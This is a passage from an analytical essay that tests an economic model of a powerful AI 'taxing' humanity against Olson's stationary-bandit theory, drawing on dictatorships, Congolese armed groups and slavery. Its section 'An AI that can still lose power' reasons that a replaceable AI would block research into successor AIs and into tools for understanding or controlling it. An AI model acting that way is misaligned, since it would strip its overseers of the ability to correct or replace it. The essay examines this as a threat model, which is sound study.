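The bargain also requires trade to be worth more to the AI than it was when people were trapped. In that case, Thompson assumes that the AI would gain less by buying zinc than by robbing people who have almost stopped producing. If that were still true here, the AI would never pay in advance. The change may be justified, because people who deliberately produce nothing extra could leave less to steal than people who are merely discouraged. But the AI would then have to be unable to force them to produce more. It would also have to come back to collect its zinc, or to take what it could if they broke their promise, which is hard to reconcile with its having only one chance.

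### Slavery, and an AI that needs nothing

Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people, but he argues that as a rational slave-owner it would have the same interest in keeping them productive as a rational autocrat. It would provide food, health care and education as far as they increased what it could extract over the long run, and it would avoid torture that reduced output. He concludes that its self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty". This would not protect them from cruelty that raised output, and human slave-owners often used cruelty for that purpose.

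If Thompson's result still holds when the AI enslaves everyone, it cannot guarantee anything close to a good life. By the same reasoning, he expects a patient AI to keep pollution at a sustainable level. But the AI has a stake only in the zinc, so it would limit pollution that made miners too ill to work and have no reason to limit pollution that made them ill after they retired.

Thompson quotes Carlsmith's warning that people "could end up permanently disempowered" as an example of the danger he is responding to. But people who paid tax forever to an AI they could neither remove nor escape would be permanently disempowered. Thompson gives a reason to doubt that an AI would cause human extinction or seize everything, and both would be much worse than taxation. Someone worried about losing control of the future could still accept every step of his model and remain worried.

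Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing people have. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might harm them by accident, for example by polluting their air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can bargain over this kind of harm if making and enforcing an agreement doesn't cost too much. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people would have to find a way to pay.

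People would have a reason to pay the AI not to pollute, but it is hard to see what they could offer. An AI that has no use for anything people own or make would have no reason to accept a bribe. If people did have something it wanted, it could take the payment and keep polluting, since nobody could enforce the agreement. Paying would make more sense if the AI were nearly self-sufficient and wanted a few things that people could supply only willingly, such as honest opinions about its work.

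The encompassing interest and the advance payments both depend on people's output remaining worth having. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that the AI would do better to use its computing power on problems such as interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to people. The essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is skeptical that people could pay for their own survival. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up less than a billionth of its income by leaving a gap for the Earth. The equivalent share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. The essay compares hoping to buy the sunlight to hoping that Arnault would trade $77 for an Oreo cookie. If the AI could earn more by replacing people than by taxing them, greater patience would strengthen its reason to replace them.

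### Responses and related arguments

In November 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the paper's abstract in a post called *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*. The post said that people who predict an AI catastrophe had failed to produce serious formal models, and described Thompson's as a welcome contribution to a literature that still had to be built. It did not say whether his assumptions were right, only that readers "may or may not agree".

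Thompson contrasts his argument with that of the economist Joshua Gans, who suggested in 2018 that a paperclip-making AI might hold back because it would have to delegate acquiring resources to other AIs, which it might be unable to control. Thompson assumes that his AI could control any helpers it made. This counts in favor of his argument, because it makes his task harder by removing a possible source of restraint.

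He also cites the economist Gordon Tullock's work on ants and termites to support the idea that economic reasoning can explain the behavior of minds very unlike ours. In a parable that also draws on biology, the cleverest bees of 10,000 BC notice how capable humans are becoming and warn that humans may one day wipe bees out. The danger is real, but the bees overestimate it because they haven't considered that humans will need them for pollination and so have a reason to protect them.

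Some animals spare others that they could easily eat. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander near their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. Zoologists think that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. A wolf that ate a young monkey would get one meal but might lose the monkeys' help in finding many more. This is close to the choice between S and T, and the wolves spare the young monkeys without anyone to punish them if they don't.

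The bees and the monkeys are both useful to the stronger animal while they are alive. By contrast, people have destroyed many rainforest species without wishing them any harm, because they wanted the land for something else. But being useful does not guarantee good treatment. Beekeepers protect their hives from disease, but they also take the honey, move hives to whichever orchard needs them and kill queens that lay too few eggs. The parable gives some reason to expect that an AI which needed people would keep them alive, but much less reason to expect that it would let them run their own lives.

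### A king who governs for profit

Yarvin's early posts describe a human ruler with incentives much like those of Thompson's AI. He proposed running a state as a for-profit company owned by shareholders. A chief executive would have absolute power over the residents, and a board of directors could dismiss the executive for poor performance. Residents would have no vote, but Yarvin expected the company to treat them well because a pleasant and orderly country would be worth more.

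Yarvin also recognized a serious problem with this plan, and Alexander quotes him on it at length in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. A profit-seeking king of California would discover that millions of his subjects cost more than they produced. Yarvin called these people "financial liabilities" and calculated, in a deliberately crude way, that killing one would often raise the state's value by a million dollars.

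His safeguards mostly required the king to care about something besides profit. Before taking office, the king would promise to protect his subjects, and he would keep his word because his reputation was valuable. He would answer to God. He would create jobs for people with few skills, for instance by paving roads with brick instead of asphalt. Anyone who still couldn't earn a living could choose to live in a virtual world, perhaps with their body sealed in a pod.

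Alexander replied that a king who makes the law can change it, and that he could legalize the killing of unproductive people without alarming the productive ones. He also doubted the promise, because Yarvin's ruler was supposed to govern without anyone's consent, so nobody could demand a promise from him. If people could, they would ask him to govern for their benefit and not for profit. Alexander later wrote that he no longer endorsed everything in the FAQ, though he still thought many of its conclusions were correct. His objection here seems sound, because the profit motive alone gives the king no reason to keep these people alive.

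Thompson's model does not show this problem because it treats humanity as a single producer. If the AI taxes humanity moderately, humanity has enough left to keep working. But a real population includes people who will never produce any zinc, and the AI could abandon them without reducing its revenue, unless their relatives worked less as a result. Yarvin also noted that improving technology might make more and more people unproductive, until eventually everyone was.

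Yarvin's explanation of why his king would be safer than twentieth-century dictators is also relevant to an AI. In passages that *Moldbug Sold Out* quotes, he argued that rulers like Stalin and Mao used terror because they had enemies who might replace them. He thought a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need terror, and he suggested putting cryptographic locks on every government weapon so that rebels could not fire them. An AI delegate would have this kind of security without any locks, but it would also have no board of directors to dismiss it. If Yarvin was right, the rulers in history who had the least to fear should have treated their subjects best.

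## Whether secure rulers protect production

Yarvin and Olson both expected a ruler with a firm hold on power to look after the economy. Yet some of the longest-serving dictators of the twentieth century let their countries decay, and a few seem to have done so on purpose. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. The country had about 90,000 miles of road at independence, and by the late 1970s only about 6,000 remained. According to *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001), Mobutu thought that roads would make it easier for people to organize against him.

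### Why a ruler might prefer a poor country

Olson's ruler compares the price of a road with his share of the output it adds. Robinson points out that a road can also threaten the ruler's hold on power, because rebels can use it and growth puts money into the hands of people outside the ruling group. A ruler who loses power also loses his share of the added output.

In Robinson's model, a country has a ruling group and an equally large group of outsiders. The rulers receive a share s of national income and pay for infrastructure. Each year the outsiders have some chance of being able to seize power, and infrastructure raises that chance. If they seize power, the two groups change places.

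If the rulers take only about half of national income or less, the outsiders have nothing to gain by changing places with them. The rulers can then ignore the danger and follow the reciprocal rule. If they take enough for the outsiders to want their position, they stop spending on infrastructure sooner, at the point where:

s × ΔY = 1 + δ × Δq × V

ΔY is what the last dollar of infrastructure adds to national income, and Δq is what it adds to the chance of losing power. V is how much better off the rulers are in power than out of it, counting all future years, and δ is their discount factor. The last term is the expected cost of losing power. If it were zero, the formula would reduce to the reciprocal rule.

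Suppose national income is 100 a year. A road would cost the rulers 5 and raise this year's income by 25, so the country would gain 20. It would also make the rulers two percentage points more likely to lose power for good at the end of the year. If they take 80 percent of income and leave the outsiders 20 percent, losing power would cost them 60 in every later year, as their income fell from 80 to 20.

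| Rulers' share of income | Discount factor | Gain from the road after paying for it | Expected loss from the added danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Any | 5 | 0 | Build |
| 80% | 0.9 | 15 | 10.8 | Build |
| 80% | 0.95 | 15 | 22.8 | Don't build |
| 80%, with mines worth another 50 a year | 0.9 | 15 | 16.2 | Don't build |

Contrary to what Olson expected, the more patient rulers refuse the road, because they care more about the years of income they might lose. A larger stake can also discourage building, since patient rulers with a 40 percent stake build the road but equally patient rulers with an 80 percent stake may not. Mines make power more valuable without making the road more useful. Robinson thinks this helps explain why governments in resource-rich African countries often adopted worse policies than those in East Asia.

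The road in this example lasts only a year. In an extension where infrastructure lasts, patient rulers also gain more from building it. Robinson treats which effect is larger as an empirical question.

Both groups could gain from a bargain. The outsiders could promise never to seize power if the rulers built the road, or to compensate the rulers after taking over. But nobody could hold the outsiders to either promise once they were strong enough to take power. Olson describes the same problem with rulers, whose promises are hard to believe because nobody can enforce them. The rulers might instead make power less attractive to seize by sharing more of what they own. Robinson suggests that South Korea and Taiwan did this through land reform when communist movements threatened them.

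### Rulers who owned their countries

Olson compared an autocrat to the owner of everything in a country, and some dictators came close to owning that much. Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 until his assassination in 1961, controlled about 85 percent of its economy and owned 60 percent of its land. His fortune of about $800 million was larger than the country's yearly output. Yet he avoided building roads that would have connected villages to the modern economy. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy by the end of its rule in 1979. Average incomes grew by 0.8 percent a year under the Somozas, the slowest rate in Latin America.

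Ferdinand Marcos acquired controlling interests across Philippine industry and made cement producers pay him 50 US cents for every bag they sold. Average income in the Philippines was slightly higher than South Korea's when he took office in 1965, but only a third of South Korea's when he lost power in 1986. Robinson found no sign that the rulers of South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore had owned nearly as much of their countries.

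These cases make it hard to believe that a large stake alone is enough to make a ruler protect production. But Robinson picked them because they were extreme, and Trujillo got his stake by confiscating land and businesses, which Olson would have expected to frighten investors. A ruler who had inherited the same share would have been a fairer test of Olson's theory.

Robinson's account of the dictators' security also fits awkwardly with his explanation. To show that short planning horizons were not to blame, he argues that the Somozas, and the Duvaliers in Haiti, felt secure for many years. Rulers who felt secure should have had less to fear from a road. They may have felt secure because they had kept people poor and scattered, but then their fear is hard to distinguish from ordinary neglect. Haiti's road network shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 in 1969, as it also would have if officials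 had stolen the maintenance budget.

In the stronger cases, a ruler refused something useful for political reasons. Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, would not pave the road between the country's two largest cities, apparently to limit the economic power of the south. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the governments of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that railways might help revolution spread. By 1850 Russia had 501 kilometers of track and Austria-Hungary had 1,357, while Britain, a far smaller country, had 9,797.

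### How security changes the decision

Britain also had an entrenched aristocracy, but it didn't stop the railways. To explain the difference, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers block progress mainly when they are secure enough to survive without it but not to survive the disruption it causes.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a new technology costs the ruler nothing and raises everyone's income, including his. Citizens then decide whether to replace him, and they are more likely to keep a ruler who makes them richer. But the technology also weakens his position, which they call the *political replacement effect*. For example, new wealth may go to his rivals. He may also know which regions are restless and keep his troops there. Once industry creates new cities and new grievances, he has to spread the same troops across the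 whole country.

The ruler allows the technology if the rise in income makes up for any added risk of losing power. The following figures come from the model, assuming that the technology raises income by 10 percent and halves any advantage the ruler has over a challenger. Being certain to stay in power with the old technology is given a value of 1.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if he allows it | Chance if he blocks it | Value of allowing it | Value of blocking it |
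|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over a challenger | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Some advantage | 75% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Nobody can remove him | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Only a ruler who has some advantage but can still be removed blocks the technology. A ruler with no advantage allows it because people would probably throw him out if he didn't, and a ruler whom nobody can remove allows it and takes his share of the extra income.

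Acemoglu and Robinson classify political leaders in the nineteenth-century United States as facing strong competition, the landed aristocracies of Britain and Germany as secure, and the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary as in between. By 1913, industrial output per person was more than four times as high in Germany as in Russia. British landowners supported industrialization even though it reduced the value of their land, which suggests that they cared more about keeping power than about protecting one source of income. Russia's rulers stopped opposing industrialization after they lost the Crimean War, when economic backwardness began to look like a military danger. They had been right to fear industrialization, since it brought unrest in the cities and eventually the revolution of 1905.

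This reading of the history is plausible, but it depends on judging how secure each ruling class felt. It is easier to call the British aristocracy secure after seeing it survive the industrial revolution. The model could explain almost any outcome if historians could decide afterwards which rulers had been in the middle.

A ruler who has no reason to block growth may still discourage it by taking too much. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005) models an economy where production needs both private investment and public goods, and where people can hide their output from the tax collector but waste some of it by doing so. If hiding wastes 30 percent of their output, they will pay a tax of up to 30 percent. If it wastes only 5 percent, the ruler can collect no more than that. He would then get back just $200,000 from the $1 million bridge that raises national income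 by $4 million, so he wouldn't build it. If people can hide nothing, he takes everything after they have invested. They foresee this and don't invest.

Acemoglu finds the same pattern with political power. Rulers whom people can easily replace tax lightly but build little, while entrenched rulers tax so heavily that they discourage work. The economy does best in between. This is compatible with the finding that rulers in the middle block technology, because the two models concern different decisions. A ruler who is hard to remove has less reason to fear growth, but also less reason to limit taxes on it.

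Acemoglu adds a more hopeful possibility, that citizens who can replace a ruler may accept high taxes as long as he spends enough of the money on public goods. This could help explain why democracies spend more than Olson's theory suggests. Olson expected majorities to tax less than autocrats, but in *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared 162 countries and estimated that, at average wealth, a completely democratic government would spend about 37.5 percent of national output and a completely autocratic one 24.5 percent. The difference is less puzzling if voters want what the government buys. In that case, the size of government is also a poor measure of how much a ruler takes for himself.

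A single ruler may encourage growth and later hinder it. In *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, Park (2024) models a dictator who invests in infrastructure. The investment creates skilled jobs, so parents educate their children to compete for them, and some of the educated children come to want democracy. In a poor country there are few such people, and the dictator invests because there is little to take. As the middle class grows, he becomes more likely to lose power, so he invests less and takes more for himself.

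Park sees this pattern in South Korea under Park Chung-hee, who governed efficiently in his early years but less well after he rewrote the constitution in 1972 to extend his rule. Park agrees with Robinson that a dictator who looks further ahead will stop development at a lower level, because he gives more weight to the opposition that growth will eventually create. Such a dictator would let the economy keep growing if the middle class were no threat to him and investment paid well enough.

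### Rulers who want something other than revenue

All these rulers want income, and they differ mainly in what they must do to keep it. Cowen questioned that assumption about motive on Marginal Revolution, suggesting that Stalin and Mao may have been trying to maximize personal power, "or perhaps something even more idiosyncratic". He also suggested that a stationary bandit might resist liberalization harder than a roving one because he has much more to lose, which is close to Robinson's argument.

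Complete security would remove a ruler's fear of a richer and freer society, but it would not change what he wants. A ruler who enjoys controlling people might keep them dependent even if they could never overthrow him.

Olson could reply that a ruler who wants power needs revenue to pay for armies and police forces, and Stalin did collect an enormous amount of it. Park also describes Stalin's early rule as a period when the leadership held back its own enrichment to industrialize. So a desire for power can lead a ruler to build factories, at least while factories increase his power. Cowen's objection matters most when power and production conflict, as they might if farmers would produce more under private ownership but the ruler would rather control the farms.

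The objection also makes Olson's theory harder to test, because any ruler who ruins production can be said to have been seeking something other than revenue. A fairer test needs rulers whose interest in revenue is clear before anyone sees how they behave.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have had many such rulers since the 1990s. Militias, foreign rebels and units of the national army have taken over villages and mines and taxed them illegally. One group, the NDC-R, had 2,377 members in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It had an anthem, carried out censuses and tax audits, issued mining permits and set its tax on businesses to compete with the government's rate.

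Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when such groups settle down. His team spent about a week in each of 239 villages, reconstructing the history of the village and its mines from 1995 onward with help from elders and households. There were 411 mining sites in all. He then compared what happened at different sites when world mineral prices changed for reasons unrelated to the armed groups.

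One of these changes came in 2000, when Sony announced it would release the PlayStation 2 for Christmas. The console needed coltan, an ore found in eastern Congo, and companies rushed to buy it. Its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose more slowly, mostly after 2006, as investors looked for somewhere safe to put their money.

Coltan is easy to tax. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can block the path and take a share. A gold miner's daily output weighs a few grams, so he can hide it. If armed groups settle where they can collect a regular income, rising prices should bring them to coltan mines but not gold mines.

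This is largely what Sánchez de la Sierra found. When the coltan price rose, armed groups first fought over the mines, and the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. They then took control of mines, set up customs posts and provided protection. The effect was strongest near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out. When the gold price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. They sold work permits, taxed people and markets, and set up courts and tax offices to support this. At the coltan mines, many groups stayed for several years after the price collapsed.

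These effects were moderate. Sánchez de la Sierra combined taxation, control and protection into an index. Doubling the coltan price raised the index at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised it in gold villages by 0.33. (A standard deviation measures how much places typically differ.) The histories also depend on memory, although he checked accounts against one another.

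The study is good evidence for Olson's account of why bandits settle. It is weaker evidence for his claim that a long planning horizon makes them gentler, because a rich mine also attracts rivals who may cut the bandits' stay short. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and tests the claim more directly, using a case where rulers suddenly lost the prospect of future taxes.

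The rulers were units of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel force that controlled most of a remote area called Basile. They collected about $65 a year from each household, ran courts and seem to have provided security. In a given year, armed groups of any kind attacked about 6 percent of their villages, half the rate elsewhere. In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched an operation to remove them. The government did this mainly as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, not in response to the rebels' conduct in Basile. The rebels retreated into the surrounding forest without a fight. They could no longer tax the villages, but they could still raid them because the army left them poorly guarded.

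Henn and colleagues compared the change in these villages with the change in others. Before the operation, FDLR units attacked about 7 percent of their own villages in a year. The operation raised this figure by 24 percentage points, and pillage accounted for about 90 percent of the increase. The increase lasted four or five years, until the army had firmer control. One villager explained that armed men who don't control a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

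The pattern of attacks suggests that the rebels wanted to steal rather than take revenge or win the villages back. They singled out richer households, which they found through spies in the villages, but not the households of officials, fighters or chiefs' relatives. They also avoided places where the army was present. The 22 attackers whom the researchers interviewed gave the same account.

It is harder to rule out that the rebels robbed villages out of desperation, since the operation deprived them of current as well as future income. A typical raid brought in goods worth about $20 per household, less than a third of what each had paid in yearly tax. But even before 2009, while the rebels still had their taxes, they pillaged villages outside their control and mostly spared those they taxed. This pattern is hard to explain by desperation and is close to what Olson predicted. *On the Ends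 of the State*, an earlier version of the study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, stated that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft "if, and only if" they expect to keep stealing for a long time. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one rebel force, especially as the researchers had sampled only 18 villages in Basile.

The same research describes a deal that can be compared with Robinson's missing bargain. Under a 2004 peace agreement, the Congolese government gave many rebels positions in the army in return for their territory. Violence did not rise in the villages they gave up. In the longer run, however, the agreement encouraged new armed groups to form, because the government could not convince others that it would never buy out rebels again. It also left former rebels with their own chains of command inside the army.

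### Tenure and property rights across countries

National rulers can enforce contracts between strangers and protect investments that take decades to pay off. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), Clague, Keefer, Olson and a fourth researcher tested whether autocrats who had been in power longer protected property and contract rights better.

They could not observe how long an autocrat expected to rule, so they used how long he had already ruled, because the risk of a coup attempt fell with time in office. Between 1948 and 1982, an autocrat had a 32 percent chance of facing a coup attempt in his first year, 20 percent in his second, and less than 10 percent in most years after his sixth. They used the logarithm of his time in office, so that surviving the first three years counted for much more than going from ten years to thirteen.

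They measured property rights using ratings of the risk to foreign investors and of the risk that a government would default, along with how fast the currency lost value and how far its black-market price differed from the official one. They also calculated what share of a country's money people held in banks rather than in cash, because people who expect the government to seize deposits, or don't trust the courts to recover them, tend to keep banknotes.

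Property and contract rights were stronger where autocrats had ruled longer, a relationship the researchers called "compelling". Rights also improved with a democracy's age. The researchers' explanation was that the laws and courts that make a defeated president leave office also protect other people's property.

The result might arise because autocrats who protect property create prosperity and therefore last longer. Clague and colleagues control for average income and growth, which should remove part of this effect. They also argue that insecure autocrats may survive by seizing property to pay their soldiers, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is. However, their sample excludes most communist countries, where entrenched parties often allowed little private property. Those countries would have been a hard test of the idea that security makes rulers respect property.

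Later results conflict. Besley and Ghatak reported in 2010 that regimes with longer tenure tended to have less secure property rights. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares monarchies with military and party regimes and finds that monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies. It attributes this to an agreed line of succession, which lets both the ruler and his supporters expect to keep their positions. If so, protection depends on how secure the whole ruling group feels about the future, and its leader's years in power are only a rough measure of that.

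Olson and Robinson could both be partly right, because most of this evidence is about seizing property, while Robinson's argument is about building things that change who holds power. A secure dictator may leave an existing factory alone because he wants its taxes and still refuse to build a road to a rebellious province. The Congolese evidence supports the claim that rulers who expect to keep taxing people rob them less, but it doesn't show that such rulers would welcome a richer society that could do without them.

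### An AI that can still lose power

An AI delegate that nobody could remove would have no reason to keep people poor for fear of losing power. It would be like the fully secure ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who allows every technology that raises his income. Roads, schools and a prosperous middle class would not threaten it. But like an entrenched ruler, it would still be free to tax heavily.

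An AI that people or other AIs could still replace would have a reason to leave farms and factories alone but obstruct research into a better AI, or into tools that would let people understand and control the one they have. Rulers like Mobutu had to let a whole transport system decay because opponents could use the same roads that carried crops. An AI with detailed knowledge of the economy might be able to hold back only the few activities that threatened it. This would reduce output only slightly, so the AI's stake in output would do little to discourage it from doing so.

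The patience that Thompson relies on would make the problem worse. In the earlier road example, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.99 would gain 15 immediately but expect to lose about 119 from a two-point rise in the chance of losing power. An AI that expected to last for centuries might give up a lot of output to avoid a small risk of being replaced.

An AI might pass through this dangerous middle position on its way to becoming a delegate. Early on, people could switch it off if it performed badly, so it would have a reason to be useful. Later it might be hard to replace but not yet secure, and it would then gain most from blocking anything that could unseat it. In the model, a ruler with no advantage over a challenger also allows progress, and people can still remove him, so the danger of the middle position is not in itself a reason to make the AI secure sooner.

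Security would help even less if the AI wanted something other than revenue. An AI that valued control for its own sake, or wanted people to behave predictably, might restrict new businesses and technologies even when they posed no danger to it. The rebels in Basile spared the villages they taxed because they wanted money and the villagers could keep supplying it. An AI with other goals would have that reason for restraint only to the extent that people's output helped it achieve those goals.

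## Whether protecting production protects people

Suppose a ruler is secure, patient and interested only in revenue, so he protects production as well as Olson hoped. He forbids murder and maiming because he lives off his subjects' taxes. This gives him no reason to protect subjects who pay no taxes, and a reason to protect the others only as far as an injury would reduce what they pay.

### What a stake in output leaves out

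Suppose this ruler takes 40 percent of a mining district's output, and so 40 percent of anything he adds to it, and has a discount factor of 0.95. The first three measures below would each cost him $1 million, and the fourth would cost him nothing directly.

| Measure | Effect on output | Ruler's gain or loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate the miners | $4 million more this year | Gains $0.6 million | Pays for it |
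| Teach their children to read | $10 million more in 20 years | Gains $0.43 million | Pays for it |
| Treat retired miners for pain | None | Loses $1 million | Refuses |
| Allow a shorter working week | $1 million less this year | Loses $0.4 million | Forbids it |

The bandit would forbid the shorter week even if the miners valued their free time at $10 million. Leisure, freedom of speech and the choice of where to live are worth nothing to him unless they raise output. His decision about the school depends on his patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra output from schooling would be worth too little to him today, so he would leave the children illiterate.

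The ruler might still give old and disabled people some protection, because letting them starve might make their relatives work less. He might also promise pensions to encourage people to work. But once the workers had retired, he would save money by breaking the promise, and nobody could make him keep it.

A larger stake would solve only part of this problem. Under the reciprocal rule, a ruler who received all of a country's output would build every bridge that was worth its cost. He would still do nothing for the retired miners, because they produce nothing. In three historical cases, someone came close to this extreme by claiming nearly everything that other people produced.

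### Slavery in the United States

An American slaveholder legally owned whatever the people he enslaved produced and decided how much of it to give back to them. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that real slaveholders behaved much like Thompson's rational slave-owner. They described planters as businessmen with commercial reasons to feed workers properly, and calculated that a typical field hand received about 90 percent of the income he produced over his lifetime.

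*Time on the Cross* caused a long dispute. Fogel and Engerman wrote it partly to refute the idea that black Americans had achieved nothing under slavery. According to EH.net's retrospective review, their claims that statistical methods were superior provoked traditional historians and drew the attention of economic historians, who were used to combing through technical details. Two of these economic historians, Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, later estimated that enslaved people received only about half of what they produced.

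Fogel and Engerman also calculated from the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter, that he whipped each worker an average of 0.7 times a year. The historian Herbert Gutman replied in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975) that the same diary recorded a whipping every four or five days. The two figures are consistent, because Barrow had more than a hundred workers. Gutman's figure better shows how an owner could use pain to raise output, because everyone who saw or heard about a whipping had a reason to work harder.

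The best evidence on how slave owners treated people who were not yet productive comes from shipping records. After Congress banned the import of slaves from Africa, captains carrying enslaved people along the coast had to file manifests listing each person's name, age, sex, height and color, so that officials could detect smuggling. In *A Peculiar Population*, Steckel (1986) used such heights to show that children were extremely badly nourished while working adults were remarkably well fed. In *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood* (2004), he enlarged the collection to 27,580 manifests listing 146,168 people. The children were shorter than children in the poorest areas of the least developed countries. They caught up as teenagers, gaining about four inches relative to modern standards, whereas most populations with very small children also have very small adults.

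The recovery began at around the age of ten, when children started to work. Hard physical work would normally slow a child's growth, so their diet must have improved enough to more than offset this. Steckel calculated whether owners would have profited from feeding children properly at a younger age. He assumed that more pork, the main source of protein, would have halved child mortality and let children start work at eight. Even then, the owner would have earned only 1.2 percent a year on the cost of the food, compared with the 10 percent return that Fogel and Engerman had estimated for buying another slave.

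This comparison matters for any argument that relies on a patient ruler, because even an owner who cared a great deal about the distant future would have bought more slaves instead of more pork. The purchase would have made him richer in the distant future too. Parents feed a small child without expecting to make 10 percent a year on the food, and Steckel concluded that the result showed how important families are in protecting children in a free society.

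The harm to enslaved children started before birth. *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* (Steckel 1985) estimates from the heights of young children that enslaved newborns weighed about 5.1 pounds on average, comparable with the poorest populations of developing countries in the mid-twentieth century. Steckel's *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves* uses plantation lists of births and deaths to trace the harm to the mothers' work, which was hard all year and especially intense during planting, hoeing and harvesting. A planter who kept a pregnant woman working got cotton that season, but would have to wait about ten years for her child to produce anything.

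Critics have questioned the heights because slave traders chose many of the people who traveled on these ships. If traders selected teenagers and adults for height but did not select small children this way, the manifests would exaggerate how much children caught up. Steckel and Ziebarth (2016), in *Trader Selectivity and Measured Catch-Up Growth of American Slaves*, matched the names of shippers with those of known or suspected traders and found that any bias was negligible compared with the four inches. A reply, *A Peculiar Sample* (2016), argued that they had misclassified shippers and underestimated how many people the traders shipped. The exact size of the recovery is therefore uncertain. But the pattern appears in every region of the South, and the plantation lists, which did not depend on traders, also show that young children were in poor health.

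Steckel found that owners adjusted food and work when price changes lasted several years, so they could not fairly blame ignorance or tradition. They calculated their own gain much as Olson's bandit does, and in this case that harmed the children.

How well an owner treated even his workers probably depended on what it cost to replace them. The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, imported roughly 800,000 Africans, but only about half a million enslaved people lived there when they rebelled in 1791. Planters could buy replacements from the next ship. The territory that became the United States imported around 400,000, and by 1860 their descendants made up most of an enslaved population of four million. Sugar was deadlier work than cotton, and tropical diseases killed many people, so the price of replacements explains only part of the difference. Still, a stake in output gives an owner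 a reason to maintain his workforce, but if replacements are cheap enough, he can do that while working people to death.

### What slavery cost the people who bore it

In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) try to estimate, in dollars, the costs to enslaved people that owners ignored. They estimate that an average enslaved person, counting children and adults, produced $60 a year in 1860 and received food, clothing and housing worth $30. The owner kept the other $30. Hornbeck and Logan then compare the $60 with three estimates of what enslavement cost that person.

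| How they measure the cost | Yearly cost per person | Cost minus output | Total for four million people, as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay people wanted for working in gangs | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus control over the rest of their time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Value people place on their own lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The lowest estimate is based on wages that freed people refused after emancipation. Landowners offered them about two and a half times the normal wage to keep working in the closely supervised gangs that owners had used to raise output, and most still refused. Free farmers in the South earned $40 a year per person, so Hornbeck and Logan estimate that the work cost each person at least $100 a year. The highest estimate is based on the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs, which suggests that they typically value their lives at 100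 to 200 times their yearly income. At 150 times, a life is worth $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest.

Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that the highest figure might be too high or too low, because it assumes enslavement was about as bad as death. Many formerly enslaved people said it was, but nobody can measure this. The low estimate is enough for their argument, because it leaves out violence, fear and the separation of families. Even after counting the $30 of food, clothing and housing, each enslaved person lost between $70 and $390 a year so that an owner could gain $30.

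Farms in the slave states produced about a third less in 1880, after slavery had ended, than in 1860. Ransom and Sutch attribute the fall mainly to freed people choosing to work less, not to the destruction of the Civil War. Someone with a stake in the South's output would have counted emancipation as a disaster, but Hornbeck and Logan calculate that it was worth as much to the country as 7 to 60 years of technological progress. They also argue that the cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, probably did more harm than good because it led owners to use more enslaved labor.

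Freedom was worth more to enslaved people than their labor was worth to their owners, so in theory they could have bought it. But few had the chance, and they could not easily borrow against what they would earn once free. Thompson suggests that people might pay a powerful AI to stop harming them, but they could run into the same difficulty.

### Leopold's Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1885 to 1908. Demand for rubber soared after the invention of the pneumatic tire. There were no large plantations yet, so all rubber came from wild trees and vines. Leopold declared that the land and its raw materials belonged to his state, and in 1892 he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, exclusive rights to the rubber in two river basins in the north. He held a majority stake in both companies.

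*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies collected rubber. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, and in one area this took ten days out of fourteen. The companies recruited armed sentries from other regions so that they would be willing to use violence. The sentries whipped or killed men who fell short, or held those men's families hostage. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for each bullet they fired, to prove that they had not wasted it. In July 1902, 44 chiefs from the villages around one trading post were in prison.

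Men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, and the sentries raided their livestock. Famine followed, and hungry people were more likely to die of sleeping sickness and other diseases. Historians have estimated that ten million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. There is no serious doubt that the toll was enormous, but the figure is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand. It also covers a period that extends well beyond Leopold's rule.

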